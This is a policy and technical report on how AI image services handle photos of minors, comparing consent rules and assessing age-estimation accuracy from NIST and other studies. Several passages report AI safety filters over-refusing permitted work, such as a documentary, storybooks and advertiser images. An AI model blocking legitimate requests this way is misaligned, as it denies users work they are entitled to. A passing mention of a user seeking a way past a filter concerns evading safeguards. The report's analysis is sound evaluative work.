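Under the simplest of three candidate rules, the provider refuses every upload that shows a minor. The best argument for this rule is that a provider cannot see who is uploading the photo, how they got it or where the result will go, but it can see how old the person in the photo looks. If a refused parent loses only a novelty, while an unprotected child may suffer lasting harm, the provider should refuse whenever it sees a child.

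The first premise is sound. The second depends on how accurately software estimates age, and this rule relies entirely on that estimate. If the filter misclassifies a 17-year-old as an adult, the rule doesn't protect them, so the provider still needs its ordinary checks for sexual and abusive content.

The premise about small losses is the weakest. An invented child can replace a real one in many adverts and storybooks, but not in a documentary about a real woman's childhood or a keepsake for a grandfather. The rule is also too narrow if it mentions only uploads, because a user can ask for a famous child by name or use a likeness the service has already stored.

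### Allowing harmless edits

A second rule allows photos of minors but forbids a list of harmful edits. Its defenders can argue that the harm to a child comes from what someone makes, and that a picture of a child in a birthday hat harms nobody. If the provider can name and detect the harmful results, it can prevent most of the harm and disappoint far fewer families.

Part of such a list is easy to write, starting with OpenAI's existing bans on sexualising and shaming minors. Its closed video app, Sora, went further with an optional setting for people who had stored their likeness. According to OpenAI, the setting limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of "embarrassing situations".

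But embarrassment depends on the child. A boy may find a picture of himself holding hands with a particular classmate unbearable, even if a stranger would find it sweet. Nothing in the photo or the prompt would be on a general list of embarrassing content.

OpenAI has moved partly away from fixed lists. It checks the photo and the prompt together, which helps when each is innocent on its own. It also now evaluates its safeguards by judging the risk of real harm, rather than by matching outputs against a taxonomy. In one test category, which mixes compromising pictures of real people with religious satire and other subjects, the main model's safeguards blocked 23.9% of deliberately difficult prompts and let an unsafe picture through for 1.64%. Roughly one in sixteen of the prompts that needed blocking therefore got past. That is a respectable result, but it excludes any harms the graders didn't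 recognise.

A provider can partly solve the problem by listing permitted edits instead. It might offer a watercolour style, a birthday card and a few costumes, and refuse any other request involving a child's photo. This would block cruel requests that nobody had anticipated. But users would lose much of the freedom that makes these tools attractive, and a stranger could still make a birthday card of someone else's daughter.

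### Relying on a parent's consent

Only the third rule is meant to distinguish parents from strangers. It allows personalisation once the provider has verified a parent's consent. Parents already decide whether a small child appears in a school brochure or a toy advert, and a company has no obvious reason to overrule them about a picture book. Under this argument, the provider's job is to confirm that a parent has agreed.

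Some evidence suggests that this is practical. *Part H* of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial found that several kinds of parental consent system worked and that services could adopt them. However, the trial examined children's access to services and content, and according to the trial, such systems rely on a responsible adult to attest that the child is eligible. An image service has to establish that the user is an adult and the parent of a particular child, and that the child in the photo is that child.

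Existing checks often stop after the first step. According to AVPA (2026), the trade association for companies that provide age checks, the main check on consent under COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy, and often the only one, is that the person consenting is an adult. Where it is the only check, an adult stranger would pass. The association has an interest in selling these checks and little reason to understate them, which makes its admission more credible.

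The second step may become easier. Biometric Update's *Parental consent in focus at day 3* describes a Dutch government experiment with digital identity that could verify the link between a child and a guardian, and AVPA is working on a technical standard for the evidence a parent should supply. Neither would show whose child is in the photo. For that, the provider would need a way to compare faces or a trusted person who knows the family. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) warns that it is already hard to verify consent while protecting the privacy of both parent and child.

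A strict consent rule would work best for children who have settled families and identity documents. AVPA points out that one separated parent may refuse consent and then find that the other has given it. Children in care may have no parent who can act for them, and research in the UK government's *Age assurance technologies and inclusion considerations* found that they often had no identity documents.

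Even perfect verification would not settle whether a parent can consent for the child. Someone has to decide about a four-year-old's birthday card, and the parent is the obvious person. The case for relying on the parent is much weaker when a 15-year-old hates the comic video her father wants to make. He may even want to humiliate her, perhaps as a punishment. Parental consent should never override the list of harmful edits, and an older child's objection should be enough to stop the request. The provider will rarely hear that objection unless it gives the child a way to object.

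Consent to making a picture is also different from consent to showing it. Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), agreeing to the creation of an intimate image does not establish agreement to its publication. The same distinction makes sense for ordinary pictures of children. A mother who approves a silly video for the family has not agreed to have it posted on the school's public page.

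### Seven difficult requests

The table applies the three rules to seven requests. The first three requests come from posts by Google's customers. The family photo is an example of everyday use, and the other three are hypothetical. In all seven, the result is assumed to be harmless and non-sexual.

| Request | Refuse every upload showing a minor | Refuse only listed harms | Require verified parental consent | Who loses |
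|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-maker animates childhood photos of women who are now adults | Refused | Allowed | Refused unless the women's parents agree | The women and the film-maker, under the first and third rules |
| Parent orders an illustrated book about their child | Refused | Allowed | Allowed if the bookseller can prove consent | Families under the first rule, small firms under the third |
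| Advertiser animates an AI-generated boy | Allowed in principle, but software may refuse | Allowed | Has no parent to ask | The advertiser, under the first and third rules |
| Relative edits a family group photo | Refused | Allowed | Allowed if a parent of every child agrees | Adults in the photo under the first and third rules, children whose parents object under the second |
| Teenager uses their own face | Refused | Allowed | Allowed if a parent agrees | The teenager, especially one who cannot ask a parent |
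| User names a famous minor | Not covered if there is no upload | Allowed | Allowed if the family agrees | The child under the first two rules, satirists under the third |
| Parents want a new portrait of a child who has died | Refused | Allowed, for strangers too | Allowed | The parents under the first rule, the whole family under the second if a stranger asks |

The documentary company tanukifilms described the first request in *Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. It wanted to make the girls in the old photos sit in an interview chair and nod, smile or look bored. The women had supplied the photos and signed releases, but Veo's child filter still blocked the photos. Under a rule requiring parental consent, the company would have to ask the parents of women who are now mothers and grandmothers. The right person to ask is the woman herself, and a member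 of staff can read her release and contact her, which a filter that only checks the image cannot do.

The picture book is harder to review because the company that runs the model never meets the parent. Davi Pereira's Brazilian firm, Wishtoria, collects a parent's consent under Brazilian data protection law and makes drawings from one photo the parent supplies. In *Request allowlist access for personGeneration*, Pereira offered Google the firm's documents on the legal basis, storage and deletion of the photos. The reply directed him to a sales representative or another forum. In *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation (image-to-video)*, a Turkish children's platform that also relies on parental consent reported that Veo had blocked its images.

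Julie, a French seller of superhero portraits, by contrast, reported in *Content policy clarification* that all 24 of her test requests to the image model Pereira wanted to use had succeeded, using photos of her own children. According to the forum reply, stylised, non-sexual illustrations of real children generally comply with Google's policy if users hold the rights to the photos, but Google does not issue documented approvals for individual uses. A small business could reasonably conclude from these threads that the answer depends on which product it uses and whom it asks.

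*Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard* describes an advertiser's picture of a grandfather and grandson walking along a forest path. Veo refused to animate it, even though one of Google's own models had generated it. *Request allowlist access for Veo person generation (minors)* describes a similar problem that the makers of an animated film had with a clay-style fictional child. These blocks followed Google's rule, which covers fictional children as well as real ones. Under a rule that protects only real minors, they would be mistakes, and the provider would need records of each picture's origin to correct them.

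The person asking may have authority over only some of the people in a group photo. A grandmother who wants a wedding photo turned into a watercolour might need permission from three households. The provider could offer to crop out the children, which helps if she wants a portrait of the bride but not if she wants the whole family. The second rule suits her best, but it is worse for a parent who has kept their child's picture off the internet and now finds the watercolour online.

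Teenagers have the best claim to use their own faces, but a service cannot tell from a photo alone whether the face belongs to the user. This problem affects adults too. The company WODI said in *Request Allowlist Access for Veo 3.1* that Veo had refused pictures of its founder even though he had agreed. Recording the face live, as Sora did when people stored their likeness, gives better evidence than an upload, but it doesn't settle who may use the likeness. The teenage girl who asked Grok to make her a ballerina was harmed when other people made their own requests, so a service that accepts teenagers should stop anyone else from using their likeness.

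The rule has to cover famous minors' names as well as their photos. OpenAI tried to block Sora from depicting public figures unless they had stored their likeness, which would protect a child actor without requiring software to guess an age. Such a block also stops a cartoonist from using the tool to draw a 16-year-old campaigner debating a president. That cartoon serves a real public interest, and a campaigner's parents shouldn't be able to veto every political joke. A provider could allow obvious cartoons about a young person's public role while refusing lifelike video.

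Every way of handling bereaved parents' requests for images of their dead child has drawbacks. The child can never agree or object, and the parents may disagree with each other. Allowing anyone to make these images would let a stranger make a video of a murdered child describing their own death, but requiring proof means asking a grieving mother for a death certificate. The least bad exception seems to be a still portrait, made at a parent's request and approved by a trained member of staff.

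For an app that anyone can use, a default refusal with staff who can grant exceptions handles these requests better than any of the three rules alone. The film-maker, the bookseller and the bereaved parents can all document their claims. The app would still refuse people whose claims are just as good but who would never go through a review for a birthday card. A short list of permitted edits could serve some of them, if the provider accepts that strangers will be able to use those edits too.

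### What the user should see

Vague refusals frustrate honest users and do little to stop others. One message, quoted in *Need assistance* on a Google forum, stated that the prompt contained "sensitive words" and suggested rephrasing it or asking for an exception. This invited another attempt without identifying the rule that applied. The advertiser's message mentioned "person/face generation" settings and gave a support code. Google Cloud's documentation explains that this code refers to children, but the message did not.

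OpenAI's video service gave one parent even less information. In *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, GunnarAndRiby describes trying to make a video of a son's teddy bear and toy rabbit and learning only that the moderation system had blocked it. The request was harmless, but because nobody had explained the refusal, the parent asked other users for an explanation and a way past the filter.

A better message might be: "We can't use this photo because someone in it may be under 18. You can describe an invented character or choose a photo without that person. If you think we've made a mistake, you can ask for a review." The word "may" matters because many people who see the message will have uploaded a photo of an adult. The wording also avoids suggesting that a parent has done something wrong.

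The message should leave out the estimated age, the threshold, the filter's confidence and the detail that triggered the block. A user who knew these could adjust a request until it passed. Giving the general reason reveals much less, because anyone who reads the published rule already knows that the service refuses photos of minors.

Offering an alternative can reduce harmful output as well as disappointment. OpenAI trained one mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn a harmful request into a safe one. In tests with prompts designed to break the rules, 6.7% of that mode's pictures violated policy before filtering, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The tests did not single out photos of minors. If a service offers an invented child, it must generate the child without the photo, or it will produce the likeness it refused to make. It should also tell the user about the change, so nobody mistakes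 the invented child for their own.

An appeal has to reach someone who can change the result. In *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594*, a customer on free support could not open a technical ticket, and the support chat could not change the setting. OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions they think are mistaken. A provider that refuses minors needs to handle two kinds of appeal. Someone who looks young is disputing the age estimate and needs to provide evidence of age. The film-maker accepts that the photo shows a child but wants an exception, which requires evidence of consent. If the provider asked everyone for both, it would collect documents it doesn't need.

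### When the provider must do more than refuse

In most cases, the provider should refuse the request and take no further action. A father who uploads a picture of his daughter at the beach and asks for a sunset has at most broken a product rule. If the provider reported every refusal to the authorities, it would accuse many innocent people, including those who had uploaded photos of adults, and make the few important reports harder to find.

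Apparent CSAM requires a different response, because a provider that blocks the picture may still have a legal duty to report it. OpenAI reports it, along with other child sexual abuse conduct, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives such reports. Its guide for companies that use its models, *Build with child safety in mind*, advises them to register with NCMEC or a local hotline before they have anything to report, because legal duties vary by country. A provider should take legal advice on what its duties cover and which records it must keep.

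A person should review requests that fall between these two groups. For example, a user may repeatedly ask for degrading but non-sexual pictures of the same girl. That pattern could justify closing the account, but a single odd edit is weak evidence of intent. Threats are more serious. Under the U.S. federal statute, threatening to publish an intimate forgery of a minor in order to intimidate or extort carries up to 30 months in prison, so staff should escalate such a message even if the service never made the picture.

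In its guide, OpenAI recommends that companies decide in advance who reviews reports, how urgent cases reach the right people and who can act against an account. Reviewers also need training and support, since some will see abuse material. If a child appears to be in immediate danger, OpenAI advises companies to contact emergency services and tell the child how to reach them. If a child reports that sexual images of them are on the service, the company should direct them to organisations that can help remove the images, such as the British Report Remove service or NCMEC's Take It Down.

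## How well software tells minors from adults

A rule protecting under-18s relies on software that can estimate age only from appearance. On clear official portraits, the best age-estimation software classifies about one in sixty 17-year-olds as 25 or older. On ordinary web pictures, where faces can be small, hidden or drawn, one pair of off-the-shelf tools missed a quarter of the images showing children. A personalisation service receives both kinds of picture, so neither figure predicts how many minors its filter will miss.

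### From a face to an age

Age estimation predicts how old someone is from a photo or video frame without trying to identify them, as Rijo explains in *Explaining facial age estimation* (2026). If a user uploads a photo of a boy, a face detector first marks the position of each face in the picture. The software then crops the boy's face and usually turns and scales it so that the eyes sit in a standard place.

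Next, a neural network converts the cropped face into a list of numbers called features. Developers train the network on many faces of known age rather than choosing features by hand, and it learns ones that vary with age, such as facial proportions and skin texture.

The last step turns the features into an answer. Some networks output a single age, such as 16.4. Others give each possible age a probability and take the average, so a face with a 30% chance of being 15, a 40% chance of being 16 and a 30% chance of being 18 is estimated to be 16.3. A third design answers only yes or no to a question such as "Is this person over 18?" Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, found that the yes-or-no versions they tested did no better than comparing an estimated age with a threshold.

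A filter also needs a way to handle several faces and uncertain estimates. Amazon's commercial service Rekognition returns an age range for each of the 100 largest faces it finds. In *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) tested two rules based on these ranges. The stricter rule flags a picture if the bottom of any range is below 18, and the looser rule flags it if the midpoint of any range is. If a picture's only face had a range of 14 to 22, the stricter rule would flag it but the looser one would not, because the midpoint is exactly 18.

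### Detectors that use more than the face

A face-based tool has nothing to measure when a child faces away from the camera. Face-and-body detectors also look for whole people, and can use clues such as head size relative to the body. These clues help with a toddler seen from behind, but much less with a 17-year-old, who often has an adult's proportions.

One part of a vision-language model converts the whole picture into numbers, which a language model processes alongside a written question such as "Does this picture contain a child?" The model then answers in words. It can use clues such as a school uniform, a toy or one person's height relative to another's, and it can often recognise a child in a cartoon.

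The same flexibility has drawbacks. A yes-or-no answer gives the provider no estimated age to compare with a higher threshold, and the wording of the question affects the result. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) asked one such model a plain question and a version that first defined a child. The model identified more of the children in their larger test set when asked the plain question.

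A language model or a list of keywords can also check whether a picture's caption mentions a child. But a personalisation service rarely has a caption. It has a prompt, which usually describes the scene the user wants and may not indicate the age of the person in the photo.

### NIST's tests on official photos

The best public evidence on age estimation comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Developers anywhere can submit algorithms for free, with no deadline. NIST tests every algorithm on photos it does not release, so developers cannot train their software on them. The first report, in May 2024, covered six algorithms, and the August 2025 edition covered 33.

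The table describes the main photo sets, using counts from Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, and descriptions from NIST.

| Photo set | Images | Where officials took them | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | US consular offices in Mexico | Small images, including some photos of printed photos |
| Border | 2.7 million | US border crossings, by webcam | Small images, often with turned heads and poor lighting |
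| Mugshot | 1.5 million | US police facilities, after arrest | Mostly larger, front-facing images |
| Application | 1.1 million | US immigration offices | Plain background, no glasses |

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age. In 2014 the best algorithm had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years on the visa photos and came within five years of the true age for 67% of them. By 2024 the lowest error on the same photos was 3.1 years. In the August 2025 edition, the algorithms' mean absolute errors for 18-to-24-year-olds on application photos ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years.

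Errors can be smaller for younger teenagers. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that an algorithm from the British company Yoti had an average error of 1.88 years for 13-to-16-year-olds in October 2024, the lowest at the time.

A low average error does not guarantee that few minors will pass as adults. An algorithm that estimates every 17-year-old as two years too young has the same mean absolute error as one that estimates them all as two years too old, but only the second would let them through a filter set at 18. An average can also hide rare, large overestimates. In NIST's results, algorithms from Cognitec and the Czech Technical University both had a mean absolute error of 2.5 years for young adults on application photos. Yet the Czech algorithm put 6.4% of 17-year-olds at 25 or older, compared with 2.7% for Cognitec's. Hanaoka and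 colleagues, who reported these results, warn against using mean absolute error to judge age checks.

### The Challenge 25 figures

Many British shops have a policy called Challenge 25, under which staff ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification, even though the legal age for buying alcohol is 18. NIST's version would accept people whose estimated age is at least 25 and send everyone else for a further check.

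In NIST's test, a positive result means that the software judged the person old enough. A "false positive" is therefore a young person whom the software passes as old enough, which this report calls a miss. A "false negative" is an adult whom it judges too young, which corresponds to a false refusal. A vendor that advertises a low false positive rate under Challenge 25 is saying that its software lets few minors through, not that it blocks few adults.

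An algorithm from the German company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate in NIST's update of 15 May 2026, at 0.017 plus or minus 0.010, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. NIST's headline rates from 2024 match its results for 17-year-olds on application photos. If the new figure is on the same basis, the software would treat between 7 and 27 of every 1,000 17-year-olds as 25 or older.

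The record has hardly changed. An algorithm from the French company Idemia had already reached 0.019 in the August 2025 edition, and the difference is well within the margin of error. But other developers have caught up. Dermalog's previous algorithm had a rate of 0.152, about nine times that of its new one.

Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, reported in September that the algorithms' ranking changes with the weight given to each age, the demographic group, the image resolution and the threshold. A provider therefore has to test algorithms on photos like those its users upload. It should also check that it can buy the version NIST tested, because developers submit prototypes that may not be finished products.

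The low miss rates depend on a threshold of 25. Idemia's algorithm put only 10.2% of 20-year-olds at 25 or older, so a photo service using that threshold would refuse about nine in ten of them. With a threshold of 18, it would refuse far fewer adults but miss many more older teenagers. As a rough illustration, if an algorithm's errors followed a bell curve around the true age and averaged 2.5 years, it would estimate more than four in ten 17-year-olds to be 18 or over.

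### Differences by age, sex and region

The chance of a miss rises steeply as teenagers get older. The table, taken from the August 2025 results of Hanaoka and colleagues, shows the percentage of people whom five algorithms estimated to be at least 25, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth. The first four age columns cover minors, so those percentages are miss rates.

| Developer | Age 14 | Age 15 | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 20 |
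|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| Regula | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| Yoti | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 24.2% |
| Youverse | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIlu | 24.6% | 33.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 71.7% |

Idemia's algorithm was nearly twenty times as likely to miss a 17-year-old as a 14-year-old. A vendor could therefore report a very low miss rate for "minors" by testing mostly on younger children. The choice of algorithm matters even more, since the weakest one in the table missed a larger share of 14-year-olds than any of the other four did of 17-year-olds.

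Software is more likely to mistake girls than boys for adults. On application photos of 14-to-17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms classified a larger share of girls than boys as 25 or older. The exceptions were one algorithm from Daon and two from Neurotechnology. Yoti's latest algorithm in that edition classified 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys as 25 or older. Differences in the girls' and boys' exact ages could explain part of the gap, but the same general pattern appears among 17-year-olds alone.

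Make-up might explain some of this weakness, although NIST did not measure the effect of cosmetics. The weakness affects the group most exposed in the Grok episode.

NIST uses region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity, which its records do not include. Some of the gaps between groups are very large. An algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics missed 4.8% of 17-year-olds on average, which would have placed it among the better ones. But it missed about 17% of girls born in East Africa, compared with 1.4% of girls born in East Asia and about 2% of boys born in East Africa. A school in Nairobi would get much less protection from this software than its average suggests.

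The group that fares worst varies between algorithms. Dermalog's older algorithm missed about 31% of 17-year-old girls born in Eastern Europe and 11% of those born in East Africa. Neurotechnology's first entry passed 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa as 25 or older, but only 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. To correct for bias, a provider therefore needs figures for the exact algorithm it plans to use rather than a general rule about which faces software rates as older. Those figures must be based on enough photos from each group to be reliable.

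Age estimation shows signs of improving. In April 2025, Hanaoka reported that the lowest average errors for people aged 14 to 30 ranged from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. By February 2026, an algorithm from the American company ROC had reduced the error for South Asian women to 2.5 years, the lowest of any submission, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. The May 2026 update also showed smaller gaps between groups among the newest algorithms. However, most of these figures are average errors, and a lower average does not establish that fewer 17-year-old girls pass as adults.

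### The effect of a poor photo

The border photos were taken less carefully than the application photos but show people from the same population, so differences in accuracy come largely from the pictures themselves. Jumio's algorithm had an average error of 3.4 years for young adults on application photos and 5.6 years on border photos, and it could not process 4.3% of the border photos. The average error of Regula's algorithm rose only from 2.2 to 2.6 years.

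Misses can increase more sharply than average errors. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports that the lowest Challenge 25 miss rate in the first round of results was 0.047 on application photos and 0.130 on border photos. The best software in 2024 therefore missed almost three times as many young people when officials used a webcam. Glasses also increased the error of four of the six algorithms in that round.

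Part of the problem is that the faces in the border photos are small, with eyes only 38 pixels apart on average. NIST now publishes errors by this distance. In Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, says his company's algorithm had an average error of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30 whose eyes were 120 to 199 pixels apart.

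Tombs considers the larger mugshots the closest match to phone selfies, which is reasonable for a selfie taken at arm's length. But the figure comes from large, clear faces of adult men, so it is weak evidence of how well the software would judge a girl in the back row of a class photo. It is also a figure a vendor chose to publicise.

Software can estimate a person's age more accurately when it also has an earlier photo of them and their age in that photo. When NIST gave algorithms this information, Idemia's average error fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years. A service that stores a person's likeness could use their enrolment photo this way if it had reliably checked their age at the time. It would have no such photo for a stranger's child in a new upload.

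### Ordinary pictures

Even NIST's worst photos show one person trying to face a camera. Kireev and colleagues instead built a test from the kinds of pictures people put on websites. They started with 2.3 million captioned images from a Google collection, used software to keep those that appeared to contain people, and drew 10,000 at random. Two of the researchers labelled each image. They agreed that 1,675 showed a child and 8,262 did not, and excluded the 63 on which they still disagreed after discussion.

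The researchers counted a picture as showing a child even if the face was hidden, only part of the body was visible, or the child was a drawing or a statue. They judged age by appearance rather than true age, so a 17-year-old who looked 21 counted as an adult, and a detector that made the same mistake was scored as correct. The recall figures from this dataset therefore mainly measure how well software finds children who look like children, whereas NIST checks its estimates against recorded ages.

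Creţu and colleagues later compared more than 20 methods on the same dataset and on a second one drawn from LAION-Face. They wanted to know whether developers could remove children from the data used to train image models, but a provider checking uploads faces much the same detection problem. The table gives the main results from both studies.

| Pictures | Method | Recall | Childless images flagged |
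|---|---|---|---|
| Children in the Wild | Language model reads the caption | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Children in the Wild | Amazon estimates ages from faces | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Children in the Wild | Amazon and caption combined | 75.3% | 8.2% |
| Children in the Wild | Vision-language model examines the image | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Children in the Wild | Vision-language model with caption, plus keyword list | 93.9% | 35.0% |
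| LAION-Face | Amazon estimates ages from faces | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Amazon, plus language model that reads the caption | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The best result from the off-the-shelf tools in Kireev and colleagues' study, 75.3%, depended on captions. Amazon's face-based tool alone found 64.1% of the pictures with children. Raising its age threshold could have increased this to at most 84.5%, because the tool found no face in the remaining 15.5%. At that point, it would also have flagged 72.1% of the pictures without children.

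The vision-language model, LLaVA, did considerably better on the same pictures without any caption. This is probably the most useful comparison for a personalisation service, which has the image but usually no description of it. LLaVA is a small open-weight model, several generations behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may well find more children, but these studies did not test them.

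The method with the highest recall, 93.9%, missed about 100 pictures of children in this dataset and wrongly flagged about 2,900 other pictures. Part of the reason for the false flags is the keyword list, which contained 556 terms and matched them even inside longer words. A caption that mentioned a "celebration" could be flagged because the word contains "brat". A provider that applied the list to prompts in the same way would refuse many people for reasons unrelated to the photo.

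On the LAION-Face pictures, the best method caught 92.4% of those with children and wrongly flagged 13.3% of those without. Amazon's tool alone caught 86.1%, compared with 64.1% on the other dataset, probably because LAION-Face includes only pictures in which software has already detected a face. This is moderately good news for personalisation, since a user who wants a good likeness will usually supply a clear face, but the tool still missed about one in seven of the pictures with children. The test set contained only 237 such pictures, so chance alone could move the 92.4% by about three percentage points either way.

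Results can depend heavily on how researchers choose the pictures. Creţu and colleagues discuss a study by Caetano and colleagues that reported 99.0% detection with a vision-language model. That study tested only pictures of children whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", and did not count drawings. Pictures with such captions probably show children prominently, which makes them easier to classify.

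Speed and cost also limit what a provider can use. Amazon's tool took about half a second per picture and cost a tenth of a US cent, while LLaVA took less than a fifth of a second on a powerful graphics processor. Adding a language model that explained its reasoning about the caption brought the total to 7.5 seconds. Image services already take several seconds to make an image, so users would be much more likely to notice an extra 7.5 seconds than an extra half second.

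### Where detectors go wrong

**Hidden and small faces** caused many of the misses that Kireev and colleagues examined. These misses matter less when a user supplies a single portrait, because a model can't copy a face that the picture doesn't show. They matter more when a user edits an existing picture. In a wedding photo, for example, a detector may find the bride and groom but miss the flower girl at the edge. One of the two researchers also sometimes overlooked a child in the background.

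In that study, a picture with no detected face counted as a picture with no child. A provider can instead treat the result as unknown and run a second detector on the whole image.

**Partial bodies** are even harder to classify. A picture of a small hand holding an adult's finger clearly shows a baby, but a face-based tool has no face to measure. A face-and-body detector may also fail if too little of the body is visible. For personalisation, the risk is fairly low unless the visible part identifies the child.

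Age estimation software trained on photographs does worse on drawings. Kireev and colleagues cite earlier research that found this with illustrations from children's books. This weakness matters most to a provider that refuses all depictions of children. A provider that protects only real minors would also need to know whether a cartoon is based on a real child, which even a perfect age estimate would not show.

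Errors about older teenagers are the hardest to fix with better technology, because many 17-year-olds look older than many 19-year-olds. Better training can reduce large errors, such as estimating that a 15-year-old is 27, but even a very good estimator will make mistakes near 18. The human labellers had the same difficulty, and the disagreements they could not settle were about age.

### OpenAI's two under-18 classifiers

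Few providers publish results for the filters they use. OpenAI did so twice, for the classifiers behind its refusals in Sora and in ChatGPT's GPT-4o image generator. Both results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what a large company achieved with purpose-built software.

OpenAI tested the Sora classifier on 4,974 images and published the counts used to calculate the rates in this table. The classifier should have flagged only the images of realistic children.

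| What the image showed | Images | Classified as a real child | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 0.7% |

The classifier missed 34 realistic children, or 2.1%. OpenAI's summary gives the classifier's accuracy as 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious ones, but the counts imply almost exactly the reverse, so OpenAI appears to have swapped the two figures. Anyone relying on the printed percentage would expect the filter to refuse about 0.7% of photos of real adults, but the rate calculated from the counts is 2.6%, more than three times as high.

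OpenAI also reported a precision of 81%. Of the 366 false flags, 323 were drawings of children. Among realistic images, precision was almost 98%, but more than half of those images showed children, a much higher share than most services would see. In the earlier example of 10,000 photos, of which 200 show minors, the same error rates would produce about 4 misses and 258 false refusals. Only 43% of the refused photos would show a minor.

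The GPT-4o classifier followed in March 2025. OpenAI based it on its Sora classifier and tested it on nearly 4,000 images, including 1,113 of photorealistic children. Its recall for those children was 0.97 and its precision was 0.80. It correctly labelled only 77.6% of photorealistic adults.

OpenAI did not publish the full counts this time, but we can estimate them from the summary figures. The classifier failed to label about 206 of the 919 adults as adults. It recognised 99% of the photorealistic people as such, so it must have labelled nearly all of those 206 as children. It therefore wrongly flagged about one adult in five, compared with one in 38 for the Sora classifier. In the 10,000-photo example, it would refuse nearly 2,000 adults to stop about 194 minors.

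OpenAI tuned its classifier to be cautious and acknowledged that it might flag younger-looking adults, so the extra false refusals are roughly what it intended. But the extra caution did not produce a higher published recall. The second test may have used harder pictures, so the tuning may still have worked. Even so, the two results show that a provider can accept many more false refusals without being able to show that it misses fewer children.

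Both classifiers scored higher than any method in the two studies of web pictures, but the tests are not comparable. OpenAI did not include drawings among the images of children its software had to catch, and it did not say how many of its pictures had hidden faces. It also gave no breakdown by age, which matters because a recall of 97.9% would be much more impressive if most of the children were 16 or 17 than if most were toddlers.

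Neither test reported results by sex or ethnicity, but OpenAI acknowledged research suggesting that age-prediction models may systematically underestimate the age of people from some racial groups. A filter with that bias would wrongly refuse more adults from those groups, while one that overestimated their age would leave more children from those groups unprotected.

The March 2025 results appear to be the latest that OpenAI has made public for a classifier of this kind.

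## Setting the age threshold and placing the checks

A provider that estimates ages has to choose an age threshold, the estimated age below which it treats a photo as showing a minor. If its software is wrong by three years on average, it will accept about 40% of 17-year-olds with a threshold of 18, and refuse about 79% of 22-year-olds with a threshold of 25. Checking the prompt and the finished picture as well catches some of the minors that the age estimate misses, but it also leads to more adults being refused, and the checks tend to fail on the same pictures.

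### How the threshold trades misses for false refusals

Those figures come from a simplified model in which the software's age estimates follow a normal distribution, a bell curve centred on the true age. Overestimates are as common as underestimates, and large errors are rare. In a normal distribution, the standard deviation, which measures the curve's width, is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. An average error of 3 years therefore gives a standard deviation of about 3.76 years.

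A person aged a passes a threshold T with probability 1 − Φ((T − a) / 3.76), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z standard deviations. A 17-year-old is 8 years, or 2.13 standard deviations, below a threshold of 25 and has about a 1.7% chance of passing. The table gives results for other ages and thresholds.

| Threshold | 15-year-olds let through | 17-year-olds let through | 22-year-olds refused | 30-year-olds refused |
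|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 21% | 40% | 14% | Under 0.1% |
| 22 | 3% | 9% | 50% | 2% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 2% | 79% | 9% |
| 28 | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 94% | 30% |

The first few years of margin above 18 provide most of the protection. Raising the threshold from 18 to 22 cuts the share of 17-year-olds let through by 30 percentage points and refuses only 2% of 30-year-olds, but raising it from 25 to 28 cuts that share by less than 2 points and refuses another 20% of 30-year-olds.

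Challenge 25 sets its threshold seven years above the legal age, a gap that Hanaoka and colleagues call a buffer. NIST does not recommend a particular threshold, because the right one depends on the use and the country.

### Where the bell curve misleads

Real software makes more large overestimates than the model predicts. An algorithm that the American company Incode submitted in 2023 had an average error of 3.0 years for 18-to-24-year-olds on application photos, the same as in the example. The model predicts that it would pass 1.7% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25, but it passed 4.7%. The gap is proportionally wider for Regula's more accurate algorithm, which had an average error of 2.2 years and passed 2.4% when the model predicts 0.2%. The lowest rate that Biometric Update reported from NIST's May 2026 results was 1.7%, the same rate that the model predicts for software with a fairly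 ordinary average error of 3.0 years.

The model uses a single curve for all faces. If an algorithm tends to overestimate girls' ages but not boys', girls will account for most of the misses, and the curve will describe neither group well.

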